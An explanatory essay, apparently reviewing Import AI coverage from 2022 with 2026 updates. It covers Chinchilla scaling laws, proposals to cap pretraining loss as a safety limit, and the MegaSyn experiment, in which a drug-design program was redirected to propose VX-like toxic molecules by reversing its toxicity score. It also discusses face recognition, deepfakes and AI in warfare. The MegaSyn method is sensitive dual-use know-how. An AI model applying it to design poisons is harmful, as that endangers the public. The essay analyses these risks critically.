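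A difference of 0.06 in loss means that the model gives the correct token about 6% more probability on average. The effect on benchmarks was much larger. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0% and the 63.4% that professional-level forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. It averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-bench tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse than Gopher on only four. On the TruthfulQA questions about common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%, though Chinchilla had no training on human preferences. Toxicity hardly differed in the models' unprompted text, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had found that it rose with model size.

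DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare. It also used a better training algorithm for Chinchilla, and four times as much text gives more chances for test questions to slip into the training data. But the improvement covers so many kinds of task that neither the algorithm nor leaked test questions is likely to explain all of it.

The constants have held up less well than the conclusion. The original estimates already differed widely: for a model with 67 billion parameters, the optimal number of training tokens was 1.5 trillion by the first method and 4.1 trillion by the third. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of DeepMind's graphs, refitted the formula and got *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. They also calculated that error ranges as narrow as DeepMind's would have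 required more than 600,000 training runs.

With the new constants, the predicted losses are about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gain half as large as the original constants gave. The best size for Gopher's budget is now about 70 billion parameters, which agrees with the first two methods and with the model DeepMind built. The replication therefore strengthened the finding while correcting the formula.

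### Clark's forecast and later practice

In issue 290, Clark called the Chinchilla result "an important insight" that "will change how most developers of large-scale models approach training". He applied it in *Import AI 291*, where he reported on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and cautioned that it could have been more powerful with substantially more data. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. According to DeepMind's first method, a model with about 140 billion parameters, trained on about 3 trillion tokens, would have made better use of the same compute.

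Clark's PaLM item also includes both parts of the Anthropic paper's argument, though he didn't mention the paper. He described the "sudden emergence of hitherto unanticipated capabilities" and quoted Google's finding that average performance on BIG-bench rose steadily with scale.

As he forecast, developers began to train on far more text, but many soon went well past DeepMind's optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, included one with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or 143 per parameter. In 2024 Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

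They did so because "compute-optimal" refers only to training compute. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations, so a smaller model needs less compute every time someone uses it. According to the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would match the loss of that Llama model with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would need about four times as much compute to run, and after some 11 trillion generated tokens the Llama model would have used less in total. This is only a rough guide, since Meta used different data and the ratio is far outside the range DeepMind tested. Clark had mentioned cheaper use as "another nice bonus", but for models with many users it became the main consideration. For the largest models, it is harder to check whether "most developers" followed, because companies such as OpenAI stopped publishing their models'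 sizes.

### Predicting loss in 2026

OpenAI did publish its losses in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two measure the same thing. Pachocki gave results for models after pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text.

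Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A year of progress raised the probability given to the correct token by about 2% at the old rate and raises it by 17% at the new one.

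A scaling law with a floor implies the opposite pattern, since each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less. But such a law holds only for one training method, and it can't be used to predict when researchers will find a better one or when a company will spend more. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the acceleration came about because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and may not last. The acceleration does contradict the idea that pretraining had plateaued, as Raschka (2026) pointed out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

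OpenAI also linked particular losses to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses are for code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. At the rate of improvement since February, the loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. The forecast gives a level of loss but does not name the abilities, a gap that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022.

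That gap matters more if developers use loss as a safety limit. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and other measures, and not pass them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own loss curve and some objections. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and co-wrote the Anthropic paper, supports shared measures. But he points out that pretraining loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows, so limiting it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

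Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much that could matter. It compares models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general index of ability still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of open weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

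## March and April: toxic molecules and AI in the war in Ukraine

Limits like those Pachocki proposed would apply to the largest and most general models. In March 2022 a small drug company reported that one of its specialised programs, running on an old Mac, had designed thousands of potential poisons.

This is a case of dual use, in which research or tools made for good ends can also serve harmful or military ones. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the chemist Fritz Haber. Fertiliser production still depends on his method of making ammonia, and he later helped turn chlorine into a weapon in the First World War.

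### Reversing a drug-discovery program

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, invited the firm to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try it with their own software, MegaSyn. They presented the result at the conference in 2021 and published it with two co-authors in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

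MegaSyn proposes molecules, other models score them on their predicted properties, and the scores steer MegaSyn towards better candidates. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted medical effect and loses points for predicted toxicity, but the researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points instead. They also steered the search towards substances resembling VX, a nerve agent that can kill in doses of a few milligrams, but did not give the program VX's exact structure.

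In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina told Scientific American that the job "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had built its toxicity models to avoid harmful drugs and had never considered that they could also be used to search for poisons. This is a good example of the hidden abilities Ganguli and colleagues had warned about three weeks earlier.

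The toxicity of the new molecules is only a prediction. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the researchers did not check whether a chemist could make them. As with the reward model in RLHF, a program that searches for high scores will tend to find candidates that the scoring model overrates. This was more likely here because the new molecules were unlike those the toxicity model had learned from. At a June 2022 workshop held by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, Connor Coley, who works on computer-aided chemistry at MIT, said the dual-use concern was obvious but "should not be overblown", because a model may be unreliable outside the range of its data (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*).

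In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins quotes a passage from the paper stating that the training data contained none of the nerve agents that the program rediscovered. The models were therefore right about at least some very toxic substances they had not seen, though this is less impressive because the researchers had steered the program towards VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* draws a narrower conclusion from the experiment, that someone can redirect a tool for designing medicines towards toxic molecules with little more than a change of sign. That would be true even if most of the 40,000 molecules were harmless.

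### Whether design is the main obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. The chemist Blum (2022) also objected, in *No chemical killer AI (yet)*, that people who want a chemical weapon don't need a new one, because a known one is easier to use. Brackmann and colleagues, including Cédric Invernizzi, who had also co-written the toxic-molecule paper, repeat this objection.

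*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes an attack as a chain of steps, each of which takes skill and resources. An attacker has to settle on a method, choose or design a substance, manufacture it, test it and deploy it. An example with invented numbers shows why the critics think design matters little. Suppose a group has a 90% chance of settling on a suitable poison, since several are known, and a 5% chance of then making and using it. Its overall chance of success is 4.5%. Perfect design software would raise that to 5%, whereas help that doubled its chance of making and using the poison would raise it to 9%.

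This calculation leaves out one possible advantage of a new poison, which is that it would not be on the lists of named chemicals that inspectors partly rely on to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Using it would still be illegal, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The advantage matters most to a government hiding a weapons programme, which would also have the least trouble making the poison. Campbell and colleagues aim their safeguards at individuals and small groups, because they expect a state could rebuild any restricted data or model itself.

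The researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals acknowledged in their paper that making a weapon still takes some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, but argued that AI greatly reduces how much is needed and that automated laboratories would reduce it further. This is a forecast, since their experiment went no further than designing molecules. Urbina and Ekins told Scientific American that the work was a first step in drawing attention to misuse. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved, thought that generating candidate molecules quickly could speed up a weapons programme even if the later steps stayed hard.

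### Proposals for controlling the tools

Most of the researchers' proposals concerned access to the software. Users would apply and wait while the owner checked their credentials, as OpenAI had at first required for GPT-3. They would then use the software through an API, which would let the owner limit how many molecules each person generated and steer the results away from toxic ones. The researchers also wanted a code of conduct for companies, ethics training for computing students and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Ekins later expanded the list to ten recommendations, including regulation of software in industry and universities.

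Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature when nobody had shown that the technology made weapons easier to build. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals can control who uses MegaSyn, but according to its paper, similar open-source software is readily available.

Campbell and colleagues propose altering the data instead, since anyone who trains a new model needs data. Before sharing a dataset, its owner would add random errors to the entries for the most dangerous substances. In their tests, this made models less accurate on those entries, whereas deleting the entries did not work reliably because a model can extrapolate from the rest. The tests used artificial data and data on a harmless property, how readily molecules dissolve in fat, so the method is unproven against a real search for poisons. Adding errors also has a drawback, because the same toxicity data help chemists avoid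 harming people by accident.

Publishing the paper raised its own dual-use concerns. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference reviewed it before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut details that the researchers had left in after censoring it themselves. Import AI did not cover the paper, but governments took notice. Ekins lists a White House briefing in March, several talks to arms-control bodies and a phone call from the FBI. He still asks in his slides whether the work should have been done at all.

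### Later evidence on chemical and biological weapons

Research on the later steps has since concentrated on chatbots, which can explain laboratory work and suggest why it went wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

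That is only four finishers in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could be due to chance. The trial involved biology and chatbots, not a molecule generator, but it supports the critics' general point that practical work is a serious barrier for beginners. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* lists equipment, regulated materials and hands-on expertise as similar barriers in chemistry, but warns that AI models are gradually overcoming them, partly by helping people troubleshoot.

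Newer models are more worrying. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). This is a company's judgement about its own product and doesn't show that anyone has made a weapon with the model's help. But the model is more than a year newer than those in the trial, so the trial's result may not hold for it. The order of the thresholds also fits Blum's argument. Anthropic expects models to help with known weapons first, whereas the 2022 experiment drew attention mainly to new ones.

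### Military contracts before the invasion

Clark wrote about dual use that winter in connection with drones. In issue 282, he reported that Anduril, a defence start-up, had won a contract with US Special Operations Command for technology to counter hostile drones. In issue 284, he reported that the US Army had chosen Skydio from 30 makers of small drones for a five-year deal worth up to $99.8 million. Skydio had first advertised its drones to sports enthusiasts who wanted a camera to follow them down a ski slope.

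Clark commented, "Many toys for rich people ultimately become weapons". The army was buying these drones for short-range reconnaissance. He also predicted that small groups of soldiers, or even individuals, would soon have their own machines to operate with. This happened within weeks in the war in Ukraine, where both sides flew ordinary consumer drones. In late April the Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to keep its products out of combat.

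### Face recognition in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. On 13 March Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Ukraine's defence ministry had begun to use software from Clearview AI, a US company that sells face recognition to the police. The software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then looks for the most similar lists among those made from billions of pictures Clearview has copied from the web.

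The report relied on Clearview's account. The company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was providing the service free and had more than 2 billion pictures from VKontakte, a Russian social network. Clearview suggested that Ukraine could use the service to identify the dead, check people at checkpoints and reunite refugee families. The ministry did not reply to Reuters.

Later in March a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed one of these uses, saying that officials were identifying dead Russian soldiers and contacting their relatives. In mid-April Drew Harwell of the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians. A group of volunteer hackers working with the government said it had informed the families of 582 dead soldiers and sent some families photographs of the bodies.

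By April there was good evidence that Ukraine used the software, but little about how often it was right. Even if it wrongly matched only one pair of faces in 100 million, a search through 2 billion pictures would turn up about 20 wrong people. Ton-That himself said that nobody should rely on a match alone. A wrong match for a dead soldier would bring false news to a family, and one at a checkpoint could get someone detained or killed.

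### The faked surrender

On 16 March hackers posted a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 that appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Bobby Allyn of NPR reported that the accent was wrong and that the head and voice looked and sounded fake on close inspection. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the video, and Zelenskyy quickly posted a real one dismissing it. Nobody knew who had made the fake, though his government had warned of one like it two weeks earlier.

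Shortly before this, in issue 287, Clark had covered an MIT study of how well people recognise deepfakes, which are videos or recordings that AI has altered or invented. The researchers collected 61,792 judgments from 5,727 people on 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fake. They showed some people the full video and others a silent version or only a transcript. People did best with picture and sound together. They were right 57% of the time with the transcript alone, against 50% for guessing, and 63% of the time for the typical silent clip.

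The study helps explain why the Zelenskyy video failed, since the video had both picture and sound. The speech was also out of character, and the researchers found that people rely less on visual clues when a speech doesn't fit what they believe about the politician. But the participants knew to look for fakes, as Ukrainians did after their government's warning. People who come across a video unprepared may do worse. Clark found the results worrying but no reason to panic, and feared that fakes with sound would be much harder to spot within two years. The Zelenskyy video is little evidence on that question, because it was clumsy and the public had been told to expect it.

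Issue 288, published a week after the deepfake item, included a story partly inspired by fear of escalation in Ukraine. In it, an industrial robot arm keeps making synthetic flesh after bombs have killed every human, until its batteries run down.

### Primer and "the era of AI warfare"

Issue 292 of the newsletter carried a news item on the war under the heading "Weaponized NLP: The era of AI warfare has started". NLP, or natural language processing, is the use of computers to analyse text and speech. The item was about Primer, a company that had worked mainly on classifying, summarising and generating text. Its chief executive said its technology was being used in Ukraine to "capture, translate and extract key tactical information in real time".

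Clark quoted Wired's description of how Primer's engineers had adapted their tools to process intercepted radio traffic. The software collected audio from websites that broadcast the intercepts, removed music and background chatter, transcribed and translated the Russian speech, and highlighted statements that seemed important to the fighting.

Both of Clark's sources, a tweet and the Wired article, relied on Primer's chief executive for the claim about Ukraine. Clark attributed it to him but did not say who was using the software or give an example of what it had found. In March the New York Times published an investigation based on amateur recordings of unencrypted radio messages that Russian troops sent during the attack on Makariv, a town west of Kyiv. The recordings were independent evidence that such a tool would have had messages to analyze and could have been useful, but they did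 not show that Primer's software was useful.

The software's accuracy is also unclear. Even if software transcribes 90% of words correctly on a noisy channel, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-word sentence right only about 35% of the time. That may be enough for finding the few messages worth a linguist's attention, but it would be a poor basis for firing at a place named in one of them.

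The heading is therefore overstated. Primer's tool, as described, sorted intelligence for people to read, and it neither chose targets nor controlled weapons. The US military had also been using AI in war since 2017, when Project Maven began using it to pick out objects in drone footage. Clark's comment under the item is more careful and has held up better. He wrote that AI was making it much cheaper to collect and analyse data, and that people use things more when they get cheaper, sometimes in ways they had not considered. That fits Clearview as well, since no army could have compared thousands of faces with billions of pictures by hand.

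By 2026 Maven had become a Palantir system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.
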